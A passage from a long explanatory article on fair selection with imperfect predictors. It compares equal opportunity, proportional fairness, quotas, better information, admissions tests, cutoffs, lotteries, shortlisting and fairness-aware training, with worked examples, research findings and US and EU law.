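| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Proportional fairness | 47 | 53 | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 41 |

The first row is less lopsided than a selection by expected quality, which would give group B only 25 places. Uncertainty helps group B a little here, because a candidate is more likely to be much better than expected when little is known about them. A group B candidate with an expected quality of 0.8 has a 29% chance of being in the top tenth, compared with 21% for a group A candidate with the same expected quality.

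Equal opportunity gives group B 70 of the 100 places. Both groups have the same number of qualified members, so the rule has to select equally many qualified people from each. The organisation can find 20 in group A with 30 places, but it needs 70 places to find 20 in group B because most of the people it picks there turn out not to be qualified. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that if base rates are equal and one group has tail dominance over the relevant range, equal opportunity selects the other group at an equal or higher rate. The same is true of max-min fairness, which maximises the number of qualified people selected per group member in whichever group has the lower figure.

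The loss was only four qualified people out of 45, but in general it has no upper limit. Suppose the organisation knows nothing about individuals in group B, so each of them has a score of 10%. Without a fairness rule, it would give all 100 places to group A and find 40 qualified people. Equal opportunity would give 89 places to group B, effectively by lottery among its members, and find only 18 qualified people in total.

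Proportional fairness limits such losses. Let u be the number of qualified people selected from a group, divided by the size of the group. For groups of equal size, the rule maximises

½ log u_a + ½ log u_b

Because the rule uses logarithms, percentage changes matter. Switching from the best allocation to any other cannot raise one group's figure by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. No group can lose more than 100%, so none can gain more than 100%, and no other allocation can find more than twice as many qualified people. With real predictors the guarantee is slightly weaker, because it also depends on the calibration error. In the extreme case just described, proportional fairness would give 61 places to group B and find 30 qualified people.

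Bachmat and Livni Navon also suggest a milder version of equal opportunity. It compares the number of qualified people selected from each group with the number the organisation could have found by giving that group every place. With two groups, it also selects at least half as many qualified people as a selection without a fairness rule. In the example, it gives 45 places to group A and 55 to group B.

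The reasoning behind the milder rule is that people whom the organisation has no means of finding shouldn't count against it. But the organisation can find fewer people in group B because its records on them are worse. Cole held that an institution should bear the burden of its own poor predictor, and by that standard the milder rule excuses too much. An organisation that adopts it should at least be working to improve those records.

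### Lowering the bar or learning more

Quotas and fairness criteria allocate places without giving the organisation any new information about the candidates. The table compares the effect of a quota with the effect of better information about group B. As before, the predictions are calibrated and there are places for 10% of the pool. The last column shows the chance that someone with a true quality of 2 gets a place.

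| Change | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true quality | Chance for an excellent candidate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 4.9% | 1.19 | 83% and 23% |
| Lower cutoff for B, equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.14 | 70% and 37% |
| B's correlation raised to 0.65 | 12.3% | 7.7% | 1.28 | 77% and 43% |
| B's correlation raised to 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 1.40 | 70% and 70% |

Even the smaller improvement in information helps group B's best candidates more than the quota does, although the quota gives the group more places. The quota mostly helps people a little below the old cutoff. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, prove that quotas generally work this way when one group's records are less informative. A quota that raises the less-known group's share, up to its share of the population, narrows the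 difference in chances between equally able people in the two groups. But the less-known group's most able members remain at a disadvantage, and the average quality of those selected from it falls. Here that average falls from 1.03 to 0.88, while group A's rises from 1.24 to 1.40.

Lazar Reich calls the two approaches affirmative action and affirmative information. In her model the groups also differ in their average outcomes, which makes uncertainty more harmful to the group with the lower average. Imperfect predictions pull people's scores toward the mean of their own group. If the group means are 0 and −1, and the scores capture half the variation in ability, people with an ability of 1 will score 0.5 on average in the first group and 0 in the second. Leaving group membership out of the predictor doesn't prevent this if the remaining inputs, such as income and debt, account for the difference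 between the groups.

She shows what it takes to close the gap by rewriting equal opportunity. Let T be the share of a group's qualified members who get places, V the share of its selected members who succeed, R its selection rate and p its base rate. Then

T = V × R / p

The group with the lower base rate can match the other group's T only if R is high relative to p, so that the group gets more than its share of places given how many of its members are qualified, or if V is at least as high as the other group's. Lazar Reich shows that in the second case, the group's rejections must also be correct more often than the other group's.

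She tested both approaches on a large US household survey, using people's answers to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with more than a high-school education paid, as did 89% of the others. The basic predictor used only assets, debts and monthly income. With this predictor, creditworthy people with less education were less likely to be approved than those with more, at every cutoff. Affirmative action lowered the cutoff for the less-educated group until creditworthy people in both groups were approved at the same rate. Affirmative information kept a single cutoff but gave the predictor many more facts about the less-educated group, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes.

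If the lender keeps its original cutoffs, affirmative action does more than affirmative information for creditworthy people with less education. But a profit-seeking lender would respond to the policy, so Lazar Reich also let it choose new cutoffs. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter overall, and the two groups' approval rates met between their original levels. It stopped lending once a default cost about 45 times as much as a repaid loan earned. Under affirmative information, the more-educated group's approval rate hardly changed, and the less-educated group did better than under affirmative action unless defaults cost the lender very little.

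The simulation treats the additional facts as free. A real lender would have to pay to collect them, and would have to ask only its less-educated applicants whether they have enough to eat. Better information can also reduce the number of places a group gets when most people are accepted. If 90% of the pool in the example is accepted, raising group B's correlation to 0.8 lowers its selection rate from 95.1% to 90%, because the organisation can now identify the group's weakest members. The case for learning more is therefore strongest when few applicants are accepted and they can easily supply the information.

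### Admissions tests

Universities face this choice when they decide whether to require a standardised test. Supporters say a test helps a university recognise able students from schools it doesn't know. Critics reply that many able students never take it. Garg and colleagues cite Joshua Hyman's finding that for every ten poor American students whose test scores show they are ready for college, another five would have reached that standard but took neither of the main tests.

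In their model, a university sees several parts of each application, such as grades and recommendation letters. Each part adds precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If P is the total precision and true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the spread of the university's calibrated predictions is given by

s² = P / (1 + P)

Spreads of 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to precisions of 1.78 for group A and 0.33 for group B. Suppose a test would add a precision of 1 for everyone who takes it, and all of group A does:

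| Policy | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 15.1% | 4.9% | 1.19 |
| Test, taken by all of B | 11.4% | 8.6% | 1.42 |
| Test, taken by 40% of B | 15.1% | 4.9% | 1.31 |
| Test, taken by 20% of B | 17.2% | 2.8% | 1.26 |

If everyone takes the test, it helps group B more than group A, because less was known about group B beforehand, so the same evidence adds more. But people who don't take the test can't apply. At about 40% access, these two effects on group B's places cancel out, and below that group B would get more places without the test.

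Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. It depends on both groups' access to the test and on how informative each part of the application is. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average quality of those admitted from each group. Dropping it raises the less-known group's share of places only if the ratio of the two spreads moves closer to one, as it might if the test were much more informative about group A.

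To see whether either policy could be better with realistic figures, they used the records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They divided the students by how well-off their high schools were, and treated grades after the first year of college as true quality. They then simulated 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places, with equal numbers from each group. All applicants from the richer schools took the test, but only 40% of those from the poorer schools did.

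| Other information, and who takes the test | Average grade, with and without test | Poorer schools' share of places, with and without test |
|---|---|---|
| High-school rank, a random 40% | 3.38 and 3.33 | 23.7% and 35.7% |
| High-school rank, the most promising 40% | 3.42 and 3.33 | 40.8% and 35.7% |
| First-year college grades, a random 40% | 3.66 and 3.74 | 29.4% and 52.4% |
| First-year college grades, the most promising 40% | 3.76 and 3.74 | 52.5% and 52.4% |

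Dropping the test improves both figures in the third row and worsens both in the second and fourth, though only slightly in the fourth. High-school rank predicts later grades weakly, especially for students from poorer schools, so the test adds useful information. First-year grades predict later grades well for both groups, so the test then adds little information to make up for keeping people out.

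Who takes the test matters as much as how many do. In the second and fourth rows, students weigh the cost of the test against their chance of admission, so those with strong records take it and most of those who don't would have been rejected. This assumes that students can judge their own chances. Many can't, and a University of California report cited by Garg and colleagues warns that some under-represented students may not apply even when their scores would be competitive. Nearly all the Texas students had in fact taken a test, so the researchers had to invent the barriers. They present the results as examples of what can happen, not as advice to any university.

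A university's best policy can also depend on what other universities do. In one of their simulations with two universities and an expensive test, the more popular university did best by matching its rival's decision to require or drop the test. When only the popular university requires a test, some good students skip the test and settle for a sure place at the other university.

Universities and governments can also make it easier to take the test. Garg and colleagues note that several American states have made a college entrance test compulsory in public schools, paid the fees and held it at convenient times. In the example with 40% access, if the rest of group B took the test, the group's selection rate would rise from 4.9% to 8.6% and average quality would rise from 1.31 to 1.42.

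## Setting cutoffs, quotas and shortlists

Once an organisation has gathered what evidence it can, it needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. It can use one cutoff for everybody, set a separate cutoff for each group, or draw lots. It can also use the scores only to decide whom to interview, which changes the kind of candidate it should look for.

### One cutoff for everybody

Suppose every score is a calibrated probability of success within each group. If an organisation selects someone with a 60% chance of success and rejects someone with a 70% chance, swapping the two adds 0.1 to the expected number of successes. It can repeat such swaps until nobody it rejects has a higher score than anybody it selects. It then has a single cutoff, and no other selection of the same size has a higher expected number of successes. The argument fails if the scores aren't calibrated, because a score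 of 70% in one group may then mean a lower chance of success than a score of 60% in another.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this result for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Selection is a burden here, and the court wants to detain people who would otherwise commit violent crimes. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit one if released, and let c be the cost of detaining a person, measured in violent crimes. Detaining someone is worth

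p − c

so the court should detain everyone for whom p is at least c, whatever their group. If it can detain only a fixed number of people, it should still use a single cutoff.

A fairness requirement usually leads to different cutoffs for different groups. If the court must detain the same share of each group, it does best by detaining the riskiest members of each, which normally means a higher cutoff for one group. The same is true if it must detain the same share of each group's members who would not have committed a violent crime. Quotas for jobs or university places also amount to group-specific cutoffs, since the best way to fill a quota is to take the top-ranked candidates from each group.

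Small quotas tend to reduce the expected number of successes only slightly. Suppose scores lie 0.01 apart in both groups and the common cutoff is 0.60. Moving one place from group A to group B replaces a candidate at 0.60 with one at 0.59, and the next move replaces one at 0.61 with one at 0.58. The total loss in expected successes is 0.01 for one place, 0.25 for five and 1 for ten.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the cost in Broward County, Florida, from the records of 3,377 defendants in the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own predictor of arrest for a violent crime within two years. For each requirement, they then looked for the best rule that detained 30% of defendants:

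| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The records show arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the scores overstate Black defendants' risk and the table probably overstates the drawbacks of equal rates. The calculation also leaves out any long-term effects of detention.

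A court that applies a single cutoff may still treat the groups differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both Black and white defendants, 20% would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The predictor uses prior arrests and other evidence to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant 20% without using such evidence. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. An organisation could produce the same pattern by accident if it had poorer data on one group.

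### Partial compromises between fairness and performance

An organisation can also narrow a gap without closing it. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) study the compromises on the trade-off frontier, which are the rules where neither fairness nor the decision-maker's results can be improved without making the other worse. They measure fairness by comparing the average benefit to each group, and prove that every rule on the frontier uses a fixed cutoff within each group. Under any other kind of rule, changing the decisions at two score levels can improve the decision-maker's results while keeping the group's average benefit the same.

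Randomised rules are therefore never on this frontier. Gupta and colleagues found that randomising could help, but the gains they measured came from using a single rule for both groups, whereas Wilms and Heitz allow a separate rule for each.

Some of the cutoffs on the frontier are maximums, which means that the organisation selects the people with the *lowest* probabilities. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 to a patient who has a disease and −1 to a patient who doesn't, because of its side effects. If p is the probability of disease, the expected benefit is

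2p − 1

and treatment does more harm than good when p is below 50%. The hospital gains 1 for each ill patient it treats and loses 0.5 for each healthy one, so without a fairness rule it treats everyone above 33%. In a simulation by Wilms and Heitz, one rule on the frontier treats the members of one group who are above 42% and everybody in the other group. To narrow the gap further, the hospital stops treating the members of the second group who are *most* likely to be ill.

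These rules reduce the gap partly by harming the better-off group. The hospital first treats people who are probably healthy, then turns away those with the greatest need because this lowers the group's average benefit with the smallest loss to the hospital. If the hospital turns away one patient who is certainly ill, it loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. To get the same fall by turning away patients with a 60% chance of disease, it would have to turn away five and would lose 2.

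When fairness depends on the average benefit across a group, maximum cutoffs can be optimal only if selection helps some people and harms others. Loans may do both, since borrowers who default can end up worse off. A Rawlsian standard avoids such cutoffs in this example, because harming the better-off group doesn't help the worse-off group.

Removing group membership from the data doesn't always prevent group-specific cutoffs. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing training method that predicts incomes from US census data without using group membership. When the method was trained only for accuracy, its decisions were close to a single cutoff. When it was also trained to reduce the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, its decisions resembled a lower cutoff for one group and a higher one for the other. This can happen because other facts about a person can reveal their group well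 enough. Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, but expect other methods to behave similarly.

The theorem covers one fairness measure at a time and assumes no limit on the number of places, but it still gives an organisation a useful benchmark. The organisation needs only the distribution of probabilities in each group to locate the frontier and see how far its current rule falls short.

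### Which guarantees survive a cutoff

A vendor's fairness guarantee may apply to the scores and not to the decisions based on them. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Mind the Gap*, write that if scores are independent of group membership or calibrated, the decisions are "no longer guaranteed" to have the same property after a cutoff. They are right about calibration but wrong about independence, because scores that are independent of group give equal selection rates at any common cutoff. Their warning does apply to scores that merely have equal averages, and they measure the disparity in scores as a difference in averages. The table shows what follows when an organisation applies one cutoff to both groups:

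| What is true of the scores | What is then true of the decisions |
|---|---|
| Same distribution in both groups | Equal selection rates |
| Same average in both groups | Nothing guaranteed |
| Same distribution among qualified people | Equal opportunity |
| Same average among qualified people | Nothing guaranteed |
| Calibrated within each group | Everyone selected has at least the cutoff's chance of success, but success rates can differ |

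In the last row, for example, if all the selected candidates from group A score 0.9 and all those from group B score 0.6, then 90% of those from group A and 60% of those from group B will succeed.

Cutoffs can also turn a very small difference in predictions into a total difference in outcomes. In an example from Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap*, an employer has hired 51% of male and 49% of female applicants in the past and knows only whether each new applicant is male or female. A predictor trained on these records gives every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. With a cutoff of 0.5, the employer hires all the men and none of the women. The paper attributes 2 percentage points of this 100-point gap to the records and 98 to the cutoff.

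They propose that regulators judge the two parts separately. Under what they call weak business necessity, an employer could pass on a difference that already exists in the outcomes but could not enlarge it with a cutoff. Under strong business necessity, it could do both. To meet the weak standard in this example, the employer would have to hire at random within each sex, because it has no other way to tell the applicants apart.

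Plecko and Bareinboim also analysed intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, supposing that the half of patients with the highest predicted risk would stay in the most acute unit. Race by itself lowered Black patients' chances of staying there, and the cutoff added to that disadvantage, although differences in health and other characteristics raised their chances. These estimates depend on an assumed diagram of what causes what.

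### Filling places first come, first served

Some organisations can't wait until they have seen the whole pool. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* models an employer who considers applicants one at a time and gives the place to the first one the predictor approves. If there are several places, the employer repeats the process. Let D = 1 mean that the predictor would approve an applicant. The chance that the place goes to a qualified member of group a is

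P(D = 1, Y = 1, G = a) / P(D = 1)

The equal selection criterion requires this chance to be the same for both groups. The denominator doesn't depend on the group, and the numerator equals

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) × P(Y = 1, G = a)

Equal opportunity makes the first factor the same for both groups. The second factor is the share of all applicants who are qualified members of group a, which the predictor does not affect. A predictor with equal opportunity therefore satisfies equal selection only if both groups have the same number of qualified applicants.

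Suppose 100 qualified people compete for three places, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. If the predictor approves all of them and the places are filled at random, all three go to group A about 73% of the time. Equal selection would make each place equally likely to go to either group, but individual applicants would then have unequal chances of a place, 15% for a member of group B and 1.7% for a member of group A.

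A test with American credit scores shows how far this can go. The scores run from 0 to 100, and 12% of applicants are Black. The lender has one place to fill and wants at least an even chance of filling it within 100 applicants. It picks the most accurate cutoffs that meet each requirement:

| Requirement | Cutoff, white | Cutoff, Black | Place goes to a qualified white applicant | Place goes to a qualified Black applicant |
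|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, within 1 point | 98 | 97.5 | 94.7% | 4.2% |
| Demographic parity, within 1 point | 98 | 98 | 97.6% | 1.3% |
| Demographic parity, within 0.1 points | 98 | 94 | 87.3% | 11.5% |
| Equal selection, within 0.1 points | 98 | 65 | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The tolerance explains much of the apparently serious failure of demographic parity in the second row. The lender needs to approve only about 0.7% of applicants to meet its time limit, so an allowed gap of one percentage point lets it reject an entire group. With the tighter tolerance in the third row, Black applicants' chance of filling the place is close to their share of the pool. An organisation that accepts very few people should therefore compare selection rates by their ratio.

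Equal selection gives the place to a qualified person only slightly less often than the other rules do (96.6% of the time, compared with about 99%). But it harms some individual applicants, because the lender refuses a white applicant who scores 97 and accepts a Black applicant who scores 65. This might be acceptable for a committee that needs members from both groups, but it would be hard to defend for loans.

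The model also assumes that people arrive in random order. In practice, the group that hears about a vacancy first gets more chances, whatever the cutoffs.

### Fair choices from unfair predictions

An employer can use unfair predictions and still give the best candidate a fair chance. Balkanski, Ma and Maggiori (2024), in *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions*, study a version of the secretary problem in which an employer has a prediction of each candidate's value, interviews the candidates in random order, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. An earlier algorithm chose well when the predictions were accurate, but could give the best candidate no chance of being chosen if their predicted value was too low.

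Under the new method, the employer mostly observes during the first half of the hiring period. In the second half, it hires a candidate who is the best so far, unless that person's value is below the highest prediction by more than the largest prediction error it has seen. It follows a different rule for the favourite, the candidate with the highest prediction. If the favourite arrives in the second half and is the best so far, the employer hires them. Otherwise, it hires the favourite only if nobody still to come might be better, allowing for errors as large as those it has already seen. If it lets the favourite go, it commits to hiring the last of these possibly better candidates to arrive, unless it finds someone suitable sooner.

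Balkanski and colleagues prove that the person hired is worth at least

value of the best candidate − 4ε

where ε is the largest prediction error. If the best candidate is worth 95 and no prediction is off by more than 5, the employer gets someone worth at least 75. The best candidate also has a minimum chance of being hired that doesn't shrink as the pool grows, however bad the predictions are. That chance can't be very high. Balkanski and colleagues cite a proof that any method sure to find the best candidate when the predictions are perfect can guarantee that person a chance of only about one third when they are not.

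The method extends to k places, so that each of the k best candidates has a guaranteed chance of getting one. It guarantees nothing to other candidates and doesn't require groups to get similar results. It also depends on interviews that reveal candidates' true value. An employer who hires on scores alone has no interviews in which to discover that a prediction was unfair.

### Choosing whom to interview

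Interviews also affect which candidates deserve a high rank. Suppose an employer has a fallback candidate worth 58 and time for one more interview. One applicant is certainly worth 60. Another has an even chance of being worth 80 or 30, which averages 55. If the employer had to hire one of them without an interview, it should choose the first. But an interview would reveal the second applicant's true worth, and the employer could hire the fallback if the answer was 30. The expected result is

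½ × 80 + ½ × 58 = 69

compared with 60 from the applicant whose worth is certain. In general, interviewing someone of uncertain quality Q when the fallback is worth f adds

E[max(Q − f, 0)]

which is 11 for the uncertain applicant and 2 for the other. How bad the first applicant might be makes no difference as long as the interview would reveal it. The fallback does matter. If it were worth 40, the two applicants would tie, and if it were worth less than that, the employer should interview the one who is certainly worth 60.

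Xu and Zhang, in *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, argue that most fairness research overlooks this difference between screening and final selection. In one example, Alice's quality is normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Bob has an even chance of coming from a similar distribution around 3 or around 6, so he averages 4.5. Alice is the better choice for a job offer. But if the interviewers reject anyone below 4.5, Bob's average quality if he passes is 6.1, compared with 5.5 for Alice, so Xu and Zhang's screening rule would interview Bob first.

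Xu and Zhang's rule ranks people by their expected quality if they pass and ignores how likely they are to pass, so someone with a 1% chance of being brilliant would rank at the top. They derive the rule for cases in which interviews are cheap. When interviews are scarce, the formula above is safer. With a fallback of 4.5, it still ranks Bob ahead of Alice, by 0.78 to 0.70.

Xu and Zhang are mainly interested in what happens when the algorithm must achieve a certain impact ratio without seeing anyone's group. If the algorithm treats its ranking as final, the best it can do is to rank people by

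expected quality + λ × probability of belonging to the minority

where a stricter requirement means a larger λ. This can favour weaker candidates who merely resemble the minority. In their second example, the groups are equal in size and quality, but minority candidates score one point lower on a test than equally good majority candidates. With λ at 10, a candidate with a test score of 3 has an expected quality of 4.3 and a ranking score of 11.1. A candidate who scores 6 on the test has an expected quality of 5.7 but a ranking score of only 8.9. (The paper prints somewhat different numbers, which don't follow from its assumptions, but the order is the same.) If interviews follow, the algorithm can put the stronger candidate first, because it no longer has to guess so much about who will count toward the ratio.

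In simulated hiring, algorithms that made the final choice lost an average of 17.7% of quality compared with a decision-maker who knew everyone's group. When interviews followed, the loss was 1.8%, even though the interviews only weakly predicted job performance. Xu and Zhang conclude that employers may be able to solve the problem without a change in the law. But in their theory, the interviewers may apply a lower standard to minority candidates. This lower standard may account for part of the improvement, and it would move the legal difficulty from the algorithm to the interview.

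A second comparison followed both kinds of algorithm with the same ideal interviews. The screening algorithm needed 6% to 18% fewer interviews to reach a given quality in the simulation, and 6% to 14% fewer with the records of 7,890 employees of a large American company. Real interviewers make mistakes, so the reduction in practice is uncertain.

### Shortlists that no ranking can produce

In *Selection under Uncertainty*, Bovens (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about shortlists without assuming an algorithm. Six people apply for one job, and the employer can interview three. Three of the applicants are certain to be worth 8. The other three each have a 20% chance of being worth 7, a 70% chance of 8 and a 10% chance of 9, for an average of 7.9. If the employer interviews the three with the higher averages, it will hire someone worth 8. If it interviews the other three, it has a 27.1% chance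 of finding a 9 and only a 0.8% chance of finding nothing better than a 7, so the expected quality of the hire is 8.26.

Bovens shows that no way of adding a bonus for uncertainty to each score will always find such people, because the value of an interview depends on who else is on the list. Suppose one more applicant has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. If there are two interviews, the employer should interview this applicant and someone who is certain to be worth 8. If there are three, the employer should interview this applicant and two of the uncertain candidates, and leave out the person worth 8. In a large pool, where one candidate hardly affects the fallback, ranking by individual scores should still come close to the best list.

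Shortlisting for potential will often help the group whose members an organisation is less certain about. Bovens suggests that selectors may be less sure how to read applications from under-represented candidates, but reports finding no empirical studies that show this. The advantage shrinks if interviews are less informative for that group, or if many shortlisted people take other jobs before the employer chooses.

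Candidates with higher expected quality may feel cheated when they aren't chosen for an interview. Bovens replies that the employer didn't know they were better, and chose the shortlist in order to hire the most qualified person. That answer is convincing when the interviews are real tests of quality, but less so when an interview is valuable in itself or when the interviewers can barely tell a candidate of quality 80 from one of quality 30.

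### Drawing lots

Cutoffs can also let a trivial difference in scores decide who is selected. To address this, an organisation can select the clearly strong candidates, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among those near the cutoff. Suppose 20 candidates have calibrated chances of success from 50% to 69%, one percentage point apart, and ten places remain. Drawing lots among them yields half a success fewer on average than taking the top ten, but no candidate is certain to lose a place because of a single percentage point.

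Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose a wider use of chance. If someone has a probability ρ of being among the k best candidates, that person should have at least the probability

φρ

of getting one of the k places, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the organisation chooses. To meet the requirement with φ at 1, the organisation can draw a plausible quality for each candidate from the range that the evidence allows, and select the k highest draws.

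Suppose the applicant who is certainly worth 60 and the one who may be worth 80 or 30 compete for one job, with no interviews. Each has a 50% chance of being the better candidate, so with φ at 1 each should have an even chance of the job. The expected quality of the hire is then 57.5, compared with 60 if the first applicant is always hired. With φ at 0.5, the second applicant needs only a 25% chance of the job, and the expected quality is 58.75.

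If two groups are equally good, this method gives them equal selection rates on average, even when the organisation knows much more about one of them. But it can miss people whom separate cutoffs would find. In the earlier example, 1,000 people, 100 of whom are worth finding, compete for 100 places, and the records on group B are thinner. This method would find only about 31 of those 100 people, while separate cutoffs would find 44 and divide the places just as equally between the groups.

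A candidate who loses a draw to someone with a lower score may think this unfair, and the organisation can't offer a reason based on merit. Singh, Kempe and Joachims would answer that a strict ranking is also unfair, because it treats people who may well be the best as if they certainly weren't. That argument is strongest near the cutoff, where there is too little evidence to tell candidates apart. It doesn't help if the scores are too low for one group, since the draw would use the same mistaken probabilities. The organisation also has to let outsiders check the draw, or staff could repeat it until they liked the result.

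### What the law allows

American law bars employers from using many of the group-specific rules described here. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended subgroup norming, in which employers compared each candidate only with others in the same group. According to Xu and Zhang, researchers generally take the law to mean that a hiring algorithm should not have access to a candidate's group. Lenders face similar bans, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

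The 1991 Act also lets people challenge practices that have a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary, and can still lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so as of December 2026 rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers.

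An employer faces less legal risk if it compares possible tests and selection rules before anyone applies. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better.

European Union law also prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, but allows more positive action. The EU's Court of Justice lets an employer prefer a woman to an equally qualified man in jobs where women are under-represented, provided the preference isn't automatic and the employer considers each person's circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a rule that favoured less qualified candidates, but accepted a German rule that reserved at least half of the interview places for such jobs for women who met the requirements. An employer may therefore have more freedom in choosing whom to interview than in choosing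 whom to hire.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets employers prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only over someone equally qualified, even when shortlisting. Bovens objects that this forces employers to rank candidates at a stage when they shouldn't. An employer that uses the same estimate of potential to assess everyone for a shortlist isn't favouring a group, but it would still need evidence that its uncertainty about each person is real.

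The law is less clear about models that are not given anyone's group but learn to make decisions as if each group had its own cutoff. Wilms and Heitz ask whether courts should treat the use of such a model as direct discrimination, since it leads to much the same decisions as a rule that names the groups.

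## Training the predictor for the selection it will serve

Besides applying cutoffs or quotas to its scores, an organisation can change the scores themselves, usually by adding a fairness penalty when it trains the predictor. It has little reason to do this if it decides on the whole pool at once and is allowed to use group-specific cutoffs, because those already give equal selection rates. A penalty is more useful when applications arrive all year and capacity keeps changing, or when the organisation is not allowed to consider applicants' groups when it decides.

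The organisation can equalise scores over the whole pool, equalise them only in the part of the ranking where the cutoff may fall, or train the predictor on the decisions themselves. The eight applicants from the opening example show how the two kinds of equalising differ. Here, applicants who hold the same rank in their own groups get the average of their two exact scores:

| Rank in own group | Exact scores, A and B | Equalised throughout | Equalised in the top half only |
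|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 and 6 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| 2nd | 8 and 5.5 | 6.75 and 6.75 | 6.75 and 6.75 |
| 3rd | 2 and 4.5 | 3.25 and 3.25 | 2 and 4.5 |
| 4th | 1 and 4 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 4 |

With two or four places, both sets of equalised scores give each group half of the places. Equalising the top half changes the scores by 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.4 for equalising throughout. But if the organisation finds money for six places, equalising only the top half (last column) gives two places to group A and four to group B, while equalising throughout would give three to each.

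A real predictor computes all its scores from the same formula instead of adjusting them one at a time like this. A change that brings the groups together at the bottom of the ranking therefore also alters the scores at the top, and can make them less accurate.

### Equalising scores near the cutoff

De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, compare the two kinds of equalising. In both, training minimises

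(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ sets how much fairness counts. Unfairness is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. Among the eight applicants it is 2.75 points, even though the average score gap is zero.

The whole-pool method calculates this distance from everyone's scores, while De Vos and colleagues propose using only the top k% of scores in each group. To choose k, they first train a predictor without a penalty and count the share of people who score above τ, the lowest cutoff they expect to use. If that share is 20%, the penalty compares the top 20% of each group. They had also tried penalising differences among scores above τ directly, but even a small λ pushed everyone's score below τ, where the penalty no longer applied.

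They measure fairness only above τ as well. If F_a(x) is the share of group a with scores up to x, their preferred measure is

∫ |F_a(x) − F_b(x)| dx, from τ to 1

At a cutoff of x, the groups' selection rates are 1 − F_a(x) and 1 − F_b(x), so dividing the measure by 1 − τ gives the average gap in selection rates over all the cutoffs the organisation might use. A second measure replaces F with the density of scores at each point. It shows how much the two distributions differ, but not how far apart the differing scores are. The team's measure of predictive performance also ignores cutoffs below τ.

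They tested the methods on three datasets, grouping people by sex in each. Two datasets cover customers who might leave a company, and those with high scores would get an offer to stay. One is public, with 7,032 customers, and the other is private, with 44,942. The third is Adult, a set of 32,561 US census records that fairness researchers often use.

The public customer data contained little difference between the sexes, so the researchers added some. Among customers of one sex who had stayed, they took the 25%, 50% or 75% who looked most likely to leave and relabelled them as having left. This raised the recorded share of leavers among all customers of that sex from about 27% to 45%, 63% or 82%, compared with 26% for the other sex. Without a fairness penalty, the average gap in selection rates between the sexes at cutoffs above 0.7 was about 20, 40 or 63 percentage points, respectively.

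With the weakest added bias, the two methods did about equally well. With more bias, equalising only the top scores gave better combinations of fairness and predictive performance, and this advantage grew as τ rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and fewer people qualified. The methods are identical when τ is zero. On both sets of customer data, a penalty could make the selection much fairer with little loss of predictive performance, and sometimes with a gain. On the census data, even a small penalty made the predictions worse.

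The experiment favoured the new method in some ways. The preferred fairness measure is nearly the same quantity as the training penalty, and De Vos and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the method's lead. The relabelled customers were the ones who already had high scores, so much of the added bias was in the part of the ranking that the method corrects. The false labels also stayed in the test data, so a predictor that gave the true labels despite the bias would have scored lower on accuracy.

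The resemblance between the measure and the penalty is not a serious objection for an organisation that wants equal selection rates and knows roughly where its cutoff will be. But the results don't show what happens to equal opportunity. And when base rates differ between the groups, scores with the same distribution in both can't be calibrated within each group, so the organisation can no longer read them as probabilities.

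### Why the best fair prediction can make a poor choice

Even perfectly equalised scores can lead to a worse selection than fairness requires. In *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups*, Zhu and Ryzhov (2022) prove this for an employer who fills one job from K applicants. The employer knows each applicant's group and predicts performance from the application, using a regression fitted to data on past employees. The selection is fair if each applicant has a 1/K chance of getting the job, whatever groups the applicants belong to.

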